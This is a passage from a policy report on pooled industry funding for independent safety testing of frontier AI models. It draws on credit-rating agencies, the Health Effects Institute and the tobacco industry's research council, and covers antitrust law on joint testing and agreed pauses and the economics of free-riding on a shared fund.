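Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that these payments affect the results. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by a bundle of loans or other debts. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business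 to lose. Neither study is an experiment, but both found the pattern that biased ratings would produce. The first also suggests that a testing organisation should separate the people who win contracts from those who write the findings.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a plan by Senator Al Franken to stop issuers of structured securities, such as collateralised debt obligations, from choosing the agency that gave the first rating. A board made up mostly of investors would have assigned an agency to each new security. The issuer would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others from agencies of its choice. The final Dodd-Frank Act required a study first, and the SEC never set up the board.

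Opponents feared that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors would treat an assigned rating as officially approved. A board could meet the first objection by giving more work to agencies whose past ratings proved accurate. This would be difficult in AI, because a dangerous ability that a tester missed might never come to light, whereas a bond eventually gets repaid or defaults.

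Franken's plan would have changed who chose the rater without pooling any money. Pooling money while letting each developer pick its own tester would probably achieve less. A developer that cannot influence who gets the next job cannot reward leniency with another contract, even if it pays for the testing. By this reasoning, the rota in a shared testing contract could do more for independence than a large fund with weak rules.

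### Two research bodies with industry money

The car industry and the cigarette industry have each pooled money for research into the harm their products might do. The car makers' institute became a respected source of evidence, while a court barred the cigarette companies from reviving theirs.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) grew out of a dispute over American air pollution law, which from 1977 required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got on badly, and each used research to defend its position, according to HEI's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions*. The head of the EPA and the industry's chief executives agreed to try a different approach, and HEI opened in 1980.

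The EPA and the vehicle industry usually provide about equal shares of HEI's core funding. By 1986 the industry's contributors included 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review that Congress requested. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018) lists a \$25 million grant for 2015 to 2020. If industry matched it, the institute would have had about \$10 million a year.

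One committee of experts selects and oversees HEI's research, and another, which has no part in choosing the projects, reviews the results. In 2000 the institute published its best-known work, a reanalysis of two large studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early death. Industry groups had attacked the studies and demanded the underlying data. HEI's team largely confirmed the studies' findings, even though those findings supported tighter limits on pollution from the sponsors' own products.

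Cigarette makers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR). *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded the companies to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to create doubt. The companies publicly promised an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business.

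CTR did have such a board. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D.*, written testimony for the tobacco companies, McAllister, CTR's former scientific director, said he had decided which grants to fund on the board's advice. He was not a neutral witness, since he had worked at CTR for 21 years and was still a consultant to it. Even if his account of the ordinary grants is accurate, CTR also funded "special projects", which the Department of Justice (2003) alleged were recommended and administered by lawyers. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal court's opinion in the case, lists them under research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers.

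*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) drew on internal company documents, some from an anonymous source. It concluded that scientific merit "played little role" in how outside projects were selected, and that the industry used the results to get good publicity and draw attention away from the dangers of smoking.

The companies could also benefit from honest research on subjects other than smoking. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* notes that the committee rarely supported work that might reveal a link between smoking and cancer. In 1959, its scientific director listed heredity first among its research areas. A scientist could study heredity with complete freedom and still help the companies suggest that cigarettes were not to blame for cancer.

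A 1998 legal settlement dissolved CTR, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* In its 2006 *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia permanently barred the companies from "reconstituting the form or function" of the council.

### Why their records differ

Both organisations took money from competing companies and had scientific advisers, so neither feature explains the difference. The main reason is probably who else was paying. Cigarette makers competed for customers, but they all stood to lose if research showed that smoking caused cancer. At HEI, about half the money came from an agency responsible for limiting pollution, which needed to know if exhaust was dangerous. Neither the agency nor the industry could fund HEI alone or easily turn it into an advocate for its side.

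How the money was routed also mattered. At CTR, lawyers could bypass the scientific board when sending money, which made the board's independence much less valuable. HEI's reviewers judge projects they did not choose, so they have less reason to defend a disappointing one. HEI Energy is an affiliated programme partly funded by oil companies. Its *Sponsors* page says that the programme selects, oversees and reviews all its research independently of its sponsors.

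Sponsors still have some influence over the Health Effects Institute (HEI). HEI consulted the EPA and industry when it prepared its research plan for 2020 to 2025, so vehicle makers could help shape the research questions. Much of the public description of HEI's independence comes from HEI itself. The reanalysis of the particle studies is better evidence of its independence, because HEI published a result that its industrial sponsors had good reason to dislike.

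HEI mostly studies pollutants that come from many manufacturers' vehicles. A finding about diesel exhaust does not single out one company just before it launches a new engine, so HEI faces less pressure than a fund that tests individual AI models would. An AI research fund could adopt HEI's rules unchanged, but a fund that tests models would need stricter ones.

Public money on HEI's scale would be hard to find for AI. Splitting the cost of the four shared testing programmes costed earlier equally would require \$16 million a year from the government, more than CAISI's entire allocation. Government funding would also balance the developers' influence only if the government wanted accurate results, and an administration that mainly wanted faster releases would do little to offset that influence.

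### How developers could influence a pool

Developers that no longer paid testers directly could still influence them through the fund's board. Directors appoint the manager, approve the budget and decide which testers qualify, so they can shape the work without altering any results. Even if a fund starts with good rules, they may not last. When the AI Safety Fund's first administrator closed, control of the fund passed to the donors' association.

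Developers can also put pressure on testers when budgets come up for renewal. Tobacco industry lawyers wanted to end the industry's relationship with a Harvard researcher named Huber because he was "getting too close to some things", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*. By 1980 he had lost his industry funding at Harvard. Similarly, if a biology tester produced alarming results, members of an AI fund could make hacking the next year's priority and let the biology contract expire, without criticising anyone. An agency that has to negotiate the renewal of its fees with the companies it oversees, as the American drug regulator does, faces a milder version of this pressure.

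Even when the budget is secure, it matters which risks are tested. A fund could pay for excellent tests of whether chatbots give advice on violent crime while ignoring whether models deceive their developers. Each report would be accurate, but together they would give a misleading picture of how safe the models were. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because tests that were never commissioned would have no results to suppress.

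Developers would also control access, because only they can supply an unreleased model, whereas any scientist can buy cigarettes or a car to test. In Gujarat, plants in both systems knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day. A developer could likewise give testers a model with stronger safeguards than the version it planned to sell, or hand it over too late for a thorough test.

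Publication rules can undo much of a fund's independence. A developer could weaken a critical report without a veto by delaying it until after the launch or by claiming that the most embarrassing passages would help attackers. Some of those claims would be correct, so a fund could not ignore them.

Pooling the money does not address testers' personal financial ties to AI companies. Tech Policy Press warns that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated, and that people who came from AI companies may still own shares they cannot sell yet. A developer could also offer one of the fund's testers a profitable private contract, which would recreate the conflict that Andersen had with Enron.

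### Tests that no developer fails

Suppose five developers decide which tests their fund will pay for. Each has a 70% chance of expecting to pass any proposed test, independently of the others, and votes against the tests it expects to fail. If every developer has a veto, about 17% of proposed tests are approved (0.7 to the fifth power). If three votes are needed to block a test, about 84% are approved.

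A majority vote is much safer than a veto for a test that would embarrass only one or two of the five developers, because their rivals have no reason to block it and may benefit from the result. But models have similar designs and often share weaknesses, and if all five developers expect to fail a test, they will reject it under either rule. These may be the most important tests, because a danger found in every leading model could justify new laws or a delay for the whole industry.

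The developers would not need to conspire, since each could give a respectable reason for its vote. A new test of deception will usually be less reliable than an old test of chemistry knowledge, and a fund with limited money may sensibly prefer the established one. Members could also accept a difficult subject but set an easy pass mark. Managers who want members to keep contributing might not put divisive proposals to a vote.

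With separate funding, a company that expected its rivals to fail a test could fund it alone, and a foundation could fund a test that every company would fail. A pool threatens these tests only if it replaces other funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a map of funding presented at ICML, strengthens the case for a wider range of funders.

Some developers might support a test they expected to fail. Anthropic's chief executive has called for an agency that can block unsafe models, and a company that wants that kind of regulation might welcome evidence that every model needs it. HEI has also used industry money for research that reflects badly on the whole industry. But HEI had the EPA as a partner, and it would be unwise to rely on developers to vote against their own interests year after year.

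### Safeguards for each kind of influence

A fund could guard against each of these problems, though none of the protections is complete.

| Source of influence | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Developers hold a minority of seats, and outside institutions nominate the other directors for fixed terms | Outside directors may gradually develop ties to the industry |
| Budget renewal | Members commit money for several years and cannot reserve it for particular testers or subjects | The commitment eventually ends |
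| Choice of risks | An independent panel chooses the tests and pass marks, and publishes the proposals it rejects | Developers may know about new dangers before the panel does |
| Access | Members agree to a minimum testing period and computing budget, and the fund publishes any shortfall | A developer may prefer bad publicity to a delayed launch |
| Publication | Reports come out on a fixed date, and a neutral reviewer can remove only dangerous details | Experts may disagree about what is dangerous |
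| Later jobs and shares | Testers disclose their interests and wait before joining a company they have examined | Some experts may avoid testing altogether |
| Private contracts | Testers do no other paid work for the fund's members | Small testers lose income |

Long commitments would give testers the most security but would not answer every objection. In the 1990s the cigarette maker Philip Morris backed the biologist Sydney Brenner's new research institute with a grant of \$15 million a year for 15 years. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reported on the argument that followed. A scientist with 15 years of secure funding has little reason to please the donor each year. Critics could still object that the gift improved the donor's reputation, and an AI fund could improve developers' reputations even if its tests were honest.

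The panel that chooses the tests needs protection from the fund's managers as well as from developers. The fund could set aside a fifth of its budget for tests that testers propose themselves, and have scientists with no role in the fund choose among them. The panel could also publish how many of its tests at least one model failed. If the number stayed at zero for several years, the models might be very safe, but outsiders would have good reason to look at the rejected proposals.

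For individual reports, Tech Policy Press recommends the "four-eyes principle", which requires a second person to approve important decisions. The second person should come from another testing organisation, because colleagues share an employer and often a financial interest. The fund should also pay for unannounced repeat tests, including some on the version customers use. Comparing the results with the originals could reveal a careless tester, or a developer that had supplied testers with an unusually well-protected model.

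Developers will probably not accept all these rules at once. Random assignment and repeat checks should come first, because they were part of the package that worked in Gujarat and a fund could introduce them without a new law. Where only one tester can handle a type of risk, the fund would have to train a second before it could assign testers at random.

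## What competition law allows

A testing pool is an agreement between competing companies. Its members might decide together what to spend, whom to pay and when a model is ready for sale. Such agreements draw scrutiny under competition law (antitrust law in the United States) because companies that cooperate on one thing can easily stop competing on another. Jointly funding research and tests is fairly safe legally. Fixing testers' fees or agreeing to hold back models is much riskier, even if the members' aim is to prevent a disaster.

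### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering any justification, because these almost always do harm. Fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output usually fall under the per se rule, which makes no exception for a good safety reason. Anyone who proves that a violation cost them money can recover three times the loss, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

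A safety argument can fail under the rule of reason too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A testing pool should therefore argue that its reports benefit competition by helping customers compare models, not that competition in AI is too dangerous.

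In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. When the object is plainly anticompetitive, as in price-fixing, regulators don't have to prove the effects. Unlike the Sherman Act, Article 101 has a written exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions and leave substantial competition in place. A common test suite could probably meet these conditions, but a pact among all the leading developers to stop releasing models would have difficulty meeting the last one. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

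The table runs from the safest thing a pool might do to the riskiest.

| What the pool does | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for shared research and tests | Low | Members still compete to build and sell better models |
| Exchanges plans and release dates | Medium, or high if rivals see each other's dates | A company that knows a rival's schedule can relax its own |
| Denies approval to a rival or a tester | Medium, or high if customers insist on approval | Members can use the pool to keep others out |
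| Fixes what each member pays testers | High | Price-fixing is illegal for buyers as well as sellers |
| Agrees to delay or withhold models | Highest | Competitors are limiting what they sell |

### Paying for research together

Developers that split the cost of a biology test can each still build a better model or sell it for less. The AI Safety Fund has worked this way since 2023 without a special exemption from competition law. The legal risk arises when members also restrict what they do outside the pool.

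Regulators in the US and Europe have acted against car makers for using technical cooperation to limit competition. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of using a joint research programme on exhaust controls to delay the controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The three companies could lawfully cooperate on the technology, but they had also agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. Members of an AI pool would risk the same charge if they promised not to test beyond the common suite or not to advertise a better result, and such a promise would also make their models less safe.

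### Exchanging plans and release dates

A tester has to know when a model will arrive and roughly what it can do, but the developer's rivals don't need this information. If one company learns that another will launch in March, it can delay its own launch or raise its prices until then, even if neither company proposes a deal.

American courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, but they can also treat an exchange as evidence of a secret agreement. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a single meeting can be enough to establish illegal coordination. The case concerned Dutch mobile operators that met once and discussed cutting the payments they made to dealers.

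A pool can avoid most of this risk by having developers send dates only to its coordinator, who tells each developer only its own place in the queue. Sharing averages would hide little among six companies, because each could subtract its own figure and guess at the rest. Technical warnings are safer to share. A developer that tells rivals about a trick that defeats its safeguards helps them fix a weakness, but if it also says when it will have a fix, it reveals its schedule.

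### Denying approval to a rival or a tester

A body that tests products can hurt the companies whose products it fails. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the maker of a gas heater said that the American Gas Association had twice refused its seal of approval after tests that were not objective. The association's members included makers of competing heaters, and gas suppliers refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to go ahead. The refusal to supply gas caused the harm, because customers could otherwise have ignored the missing seal. An AI pool would be closer to this case if large cloud companies agreed to carry only the models it had approved.

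The best-known case on insiders capturing a standards body is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society, ASME, writes boiler safety codes that many states and cities adopt as law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a rival version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer.

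A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and his colleagues worked with the subcommittee's chairman on a letter asking ASME about devices with a time delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the same chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, on ASME letterhead, suggested that such a device might be unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it against Hydrolevel. The Supreme Court held ASME liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it.

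In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the problem was the members' votes. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many governments adopt. Its expert panel had approved plastic conduit, tubing that protects a building's wires, but the members had to confirm the change at their 1980 annual meeting. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people, including employees' spouses, to join the association and vote against the change, and paid more than \$100,000 for their membership and attendance. The proposal lost by 394 to 390.

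The Supreme Court held that a company that has a financial interest in a private association's standard and helps to decide it is not immune from antitrust liability for the standard's direct effect on the market. The Court rejected the argument of Allied Tube, the largest steel conduit maker, that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law allows. Following the association's rules did not give the steel makers immunity.

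A developer's employee who drafts a pass mark and then interprets it for a competitor's model would be in much the same position as the ASME volunteers. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would run this risk if its founders' staff held such posts. A pool could let developers comment on drafts but leave votes and rulings on particular models to people with no stake in the result.

Excluded testers can also sue. A pool may turn away a tester with poor security, but it should publish its criteria in advance, give reasons and offer an appeal. If members dropped a tester because it had embarrassed one of them, and agreed that none would hire it privately, a court could treat that as a boycott.

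### Fixing testers' fees

Companies that agree on a maximum price for something they buy form a buyers' cartel. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), three California refiners had agreed to pay farmers a uniform price for sugar beets. The Supreme Court found this illegal even though it harmed sellers rather than consumers.

The rule also covers pay. American universities once capped the salaries of some assistant basketball coaches at \$16,000 a year to save money, and a federal appeals court struck down the cap in *Law v. NCAA* (1998). The court did not accept cutting costs as a justification, so a fund that capped pay to save money probably could not rely on it either.

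Suppose a hacking test costs \$250,000 in an open market, and six developers that each order four a year agree to pay no more than \$150,000. Together, testers would lose \$2.4 million a year. They could not easily find other buyers, because these developers are most of the market for tests of unreleased frontier models. Some testers would cut staff or leave the field, and there would be less testing.

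In genuine joint buying, the fund buys the tests itself, with common money and through open bids. This can lower costs without dictating what any developer pays elsewhere, but the fund's market share could still be a problem. Until 2023, the US agencies normally did not challenge joint purchasing by health-care providers if it covered less than 35% of sales in the market and met other conditions. The European Commission's guidelines use a threshold of 15% for joint purchasing in general. A pool of all the leading developers would exceed both thresholds.

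A shared contract with a common price list is riskier than a fund, because each developer still buys for itself at an agreed price. It would be safer for each tester to post its own prices. Antitrust law also complicates one of the best protections for testers' independence, an agreement among members that approved testers may do no other paid work for them. Such an agreement leaves testers with even fewer places to sell their services. A narrower rule would restrict testers less if it barred a tester from private work for a developer only while it was examining that developer's models.

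### Agreeing to hold back a model

Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the problem and found a way to reduce it.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If a tester publishes the failure and each developer decides alone what to do, there is little risk, because section 1 requires an agreement. If all the developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could condemn it per se as a limit on output. Felstead thinks an arrangement would be easier to defend if each developer signed separately with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm promises, checks and penalties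 for companies that don't comply, are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

A developer's promise not to release its own model until that model passes testing is easier to justify than a promise to stop when a rival's model fails. But even an ordinary minimum testing period, such as four weeks with a tester before launch, is an agreement among all members of a pool to sell slightly later than they might have. A pool could instead require four weeks of access for a full report but let members launch sooner if they give public notice that the test is unfinished. That would lower the legal risk, but it would also reduce the pressure on members to wait.

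Four paying users filed a proposed class action in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the four companies agreed to slow AI development and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

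The users will have to prove that the companies actually agreed, since companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the users do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Felstead notes that a law requiring every developer to delay a dangerous model would remove most of the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

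### Protections and their limits

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a research law in 1984, guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues them can recover only the actual loss, not triple that amount. The Act does not protect exchanges of prices or marketing plans that the venture does not reasonably need. A fund that builds test suites would fit the Act well, but an agreement to delay models would not.

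Congress extended the Act to standards bodies in 2004. The extension covers writing a standard and using it to check products, provided the body is open and balanced, seeks consensus and allows appeals. It protects the organisation but not the companies that take part, which could still owe triple damages for misusing the process.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the Act is rarely useful for AI security, because researchers who spot a new danger need to call their counterparts at once and have no time to draft a contract. That criticism is fair for emergencies, but a testing pool would have written agreements anyway, so it could file its notice before it received its first model.

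A company that wants more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, gives advisory opinions. Both often take months, and neither stops states or private plaintiffs from suing. The wait is partly the agencies' choice, since during the COVID-19 pandemic they promised answers on public health projects within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

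An independent administrator can also help by keeping rivals' secrets apart and choosing testers without asking members to agree on anything. Koivula and Tlaie's plan in Tech Policy Press gives their fund to a separate nonprofit partly to ease antitrust concerns. But a separate legal entity isn't enough if the members control it. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that American football teams could still be liable for agreements made through a jointly owned company.

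Government supervision offers the strongest protection from antitrust liability. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), brokers escaped liability for fixed commissions, which would normally be price-fixing, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to review them. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their direct wires to a Texas dealer without telling him why. It had no immunity because the commission could not review that kind of decision. A body like FINRA would therefore need an agency with real authority over each decision that might harm a competitor. State supervision works similarly. In 2015, North Carolina's dental board was denied immunity because practising dentists controlled it and no state official actively supervised them.

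Encouragement from officials gives companies much less protection than formal immunity does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies defended fixing prices by saying that the government had known and approved. The Supreme Court said that only the procedure Congress had set out could have given them immunity. The six companies that signed the White House accord promised to meet regularly about common standards. The president's signature does not by itself make everything they agree to at those meetings legal.

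### Missing guidance and a proposed exemption

From 2000 to 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department had joint guidelines for companies on working with competitors. The guidelines included "antitrust safety zones" to make enforcement more predictable, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 without replacing them and advised businesses to read the statutes and case law, according to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*.

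The guidelines' main safety zone covered groups with no more than 20% of a market. A pool of leading developers would have been too big to qualify, so losing that zone made no difference to it. But the guidelines also explained how officials would analyse larger groups, and company lawyers now have to work that out from court decisions.

On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, called for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Just Security lists similar requests from RAND and several other organisations. When it published that list in the summer, the agencies had issued nothing on AI security. Competition experts were still asking for guidance in November.

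The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is a more specific proposal. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with a companion bill in the House. It would exempt companies from competition law when they share information or assistance in good faith to test for or reduce certain dangers, including help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control and theft by a hostile country. Assistance includes staff, data, computers and "other resources", which could probably include money for a common fund.

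The bill would also allow companies to delay or limit AI together if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the planned restriction. They would not have to wait for approval, and the public would not see the notice. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what they did served another purpose. The Justice Department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the danger.

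Most of a testing pool's work would fall under the first exemption, which does not permit price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information. Blacklists and agreed fees for testers would therefore remain as risky as they are now. Tests for everyday harms, such as advice on self-harm, would get no new protection because they are not on the list. The bill also would not affect Article 101 in Europe.

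*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill. Representative Bob Latta also offered similar wording in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives).

### A real obstacle or an excuse?

Supporters of an exemption say that the law already stops useful work. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Distillation means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often say in private that in-house lawyers are a central reason the companies don't cooperate more.

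In 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the next year. Just Security's contributors helped develop the AI proposal, so they have an interest in presenting the problem as serious, but the cybersecurity precedent supports them.

Some critics doubt the companies' motives for seeking an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that he was not alone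 in the administration. The lawyer Evan Miller takes a milder view, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought clear government regulation would be better than letting companies coordinate. The contributors were anonymous. They were asked about slowing the release of new capabilities, so their answers are more relevant to agreed delays than to paying for tests.

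Amodei asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace, whereas OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). They can both be right because they were talking about different activities. Rivals can already fund research, share a test suite and publish results, and several have done so. Antitrust concerns justify getting good legal advice on these activities but are a poor reason to avoid them. However, anyone advising a developer today would have good grounds to oppose a binding promise to stop together.

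### Small and open-model developers

A common testing body could make it harder for new companies to compete, even if its members never discuss prices. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares AI safety rules to an approval system for cheap generic drugs that the makers of the expensive originals designed. 李 reports a worry that developers of open models, which anyone can download, would have little say in the planned standards authority's rules.

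In August the White House gave a selected group of technology companies a preview of its framework for reviewing frontier models, and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a letter from more than 25 organisations that wanted the framework published. A company that sees the rules months before its rivals do can design its next model to meet them.

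Shared testing can also help newcomers. At the prices in the earlier six-developer example, a startup that built its own suites for hacking, biology, chemistry and deception would spend nearly \$9 million on its first model. Using a pool's suites, it would spend about \$1 million, and a fund could waive part of that. Small companies also have fewer lawyers to approve informal cooperation, and most cannot join the discussions inside the Frontier Model Forum, so clear rules would help them more than they would help Google.

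A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and block it, but once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can take it back or stop them from removing its safeguards. Testing open models without their safeguards is therefore reasonable and does not discriminate against them, but failing every model that its developer cannot monitor would, because it would exclude harmless open models along with dangerous ones. Whether a model passes should depend on how much harm it could do in the form its developer releases.

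The pool would also have to let non-members use its tests at the members' price, and publish each new requirement to everyone on the same day. A small developer that failed a test could ask for a second one from a different tester, and take any dispute to someone who does not work for a competitor.

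## Who pays when others can benefit for free

If a pool lets non-members use its tests on the same terms as members, small companies get a fair chance, but every developer has less reason to pay. A company can read the published methods without contributing, and it still benefits if testing increases public trust in AI or prevents a disaster. This free-riding tends to leave a voluntary pool smaller than the developers would like.

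### Thirty cents on the dollar

Suppose six developers are considering a common testing fund, and each dollar in it is worth 30 cents to each of them, perhaps because testing reduces the chance of an accident that would frighten customers. Together they gain \$1.80 from every dollar, but the company that pays it loses 70 cents on balance. The table shows the results if every payer contributes \$10 million.

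| Companies that pay | Size of the fund | Net result for each payer | Gain for each company that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | \$10 million | Loses \$7 million | \$3 million |
| 3 | \$30 million | Loses \$1 million | \$9 million |
| 4 | \$40 million | Gains \$2 million | \$12 million |
| 5 | \$50 million | Gains \$5 million | \$15 million |
| 6 | \$60 million | Gains \$8 million | None stay out |

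If all six companies pay \$10 million, each ends up \$8 million better off. But whatever the others do, a company that keeps its \$10 million gives up only \$3 million in benefits, so it ends up \$7 million better off than if it had paid. If all six reason this way, there is no fund and nobody gains.

These figures are invented, and real developers have some reason to be more cooperative, because they would face the same choice every year and could see who had paid. A company that withheld its share would gain \$7 million once, but if the others then stopped paying too, it would lose \$8 million in every later year. This threat is weak, though, because the others can carry it out only by ending a fund they value.

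Even if the developers cooperated perfectly, they would probably pay for too little testing. The \$1.80 includes only their own gains, not the benefit to people whom a biological or computer attack would harm.

### When paying becomes worthwhile

A fund can survive if one developer gains more than a dollar from each dollar it pays. Suppose the largest company gains \$1.10 and the other five gain 14 cents each, which keeps the total at \$1.80. The largest company will pay even if nobody else does. But it will stop once the most useful tests are in place and it would gain less than a dollar from paying another. If everyone's gains shrink in proportion, the next dollar would still be worth about \$1.64 to the group at that point. The fund would be too small, and its testers would depend on one company again.

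With conditional pledges, each company promises \$10 million but owes nothing until enough others have promised too, so none has to fear paying alone. If all six must sign, each company gains \$8 million if the fund goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. All six then have a reason to sign, but a single refusal stops the fund. If only four must sign, no single company can block it. But the two that stay out gain \$12 million each, while the four that pay gain \$2 million each, so the companies may all wait for someone else to sign.

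If only payers receive the benefit, a fund with six members is stable, because a company that left would lose its \$8 million gain. Starting the fund is still difficult, because no company comes out ahead until at least four pay. In practice, a pool can withhold only some of its benefits. A company that gets the others for free would need more than \$7 million in additional benefits to make its \$10 million contribution worthwhile.

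### What a pool can withhold

A certificate is the easiest benefit to withhold from non-members, though its value depends on how much weight customers and insurers give it. A pool can also test members' models before those of other developers. It can share private findings with members, such as a detailed account of how an attacker got past a model's safeguards, and help them fix the problem.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) already gives its members a benefit that outsiders don't get. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies are using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models. Copying threatens the members' revenue, so help detecting it is probably a stronger reason to pay dues than research on biological risks.

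Most of the Frontier Model Forum's other work is available to everyone. In 2026 it published guidance on securing AI agents and on testing models in several languages, which engineers at any company can use. A pool also cannot withhold public trust from companies that do not contribute, because many customers will not know which developers paid for the testing that reassured them. It also cannot limit the harm from a disaster to the companies that refused to help prevent it.

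A pool should share urgent warnings widely, even though it could withhold them from nonmembers. If testers found a simple trick that made most models help with a dangerous virus and told only members, nonmembers' models would stay dangerous. The pool should reserve certificates and quicker tests for those who pay, within the limits that competition law sets on shutting out rivals.

### Who has joined what

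The table shows where developers stood in early December 2026 on the FMF, the White House accord and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Nvidia is better known for its chips, but it signed the accord.

| Developer | FMF | White House accord | Planning SAFA | What its leaders have said or done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Signed | Yes | Called for an agency that can block releases |
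| Google | Member | Signed | Yes | Proposed an industry-funded standards body |
| OpenAI | Member | Signed | Yes | Called for national and international standards |
| Microsoft | Member | Did not sign | No | Endorsed Google's proposal |
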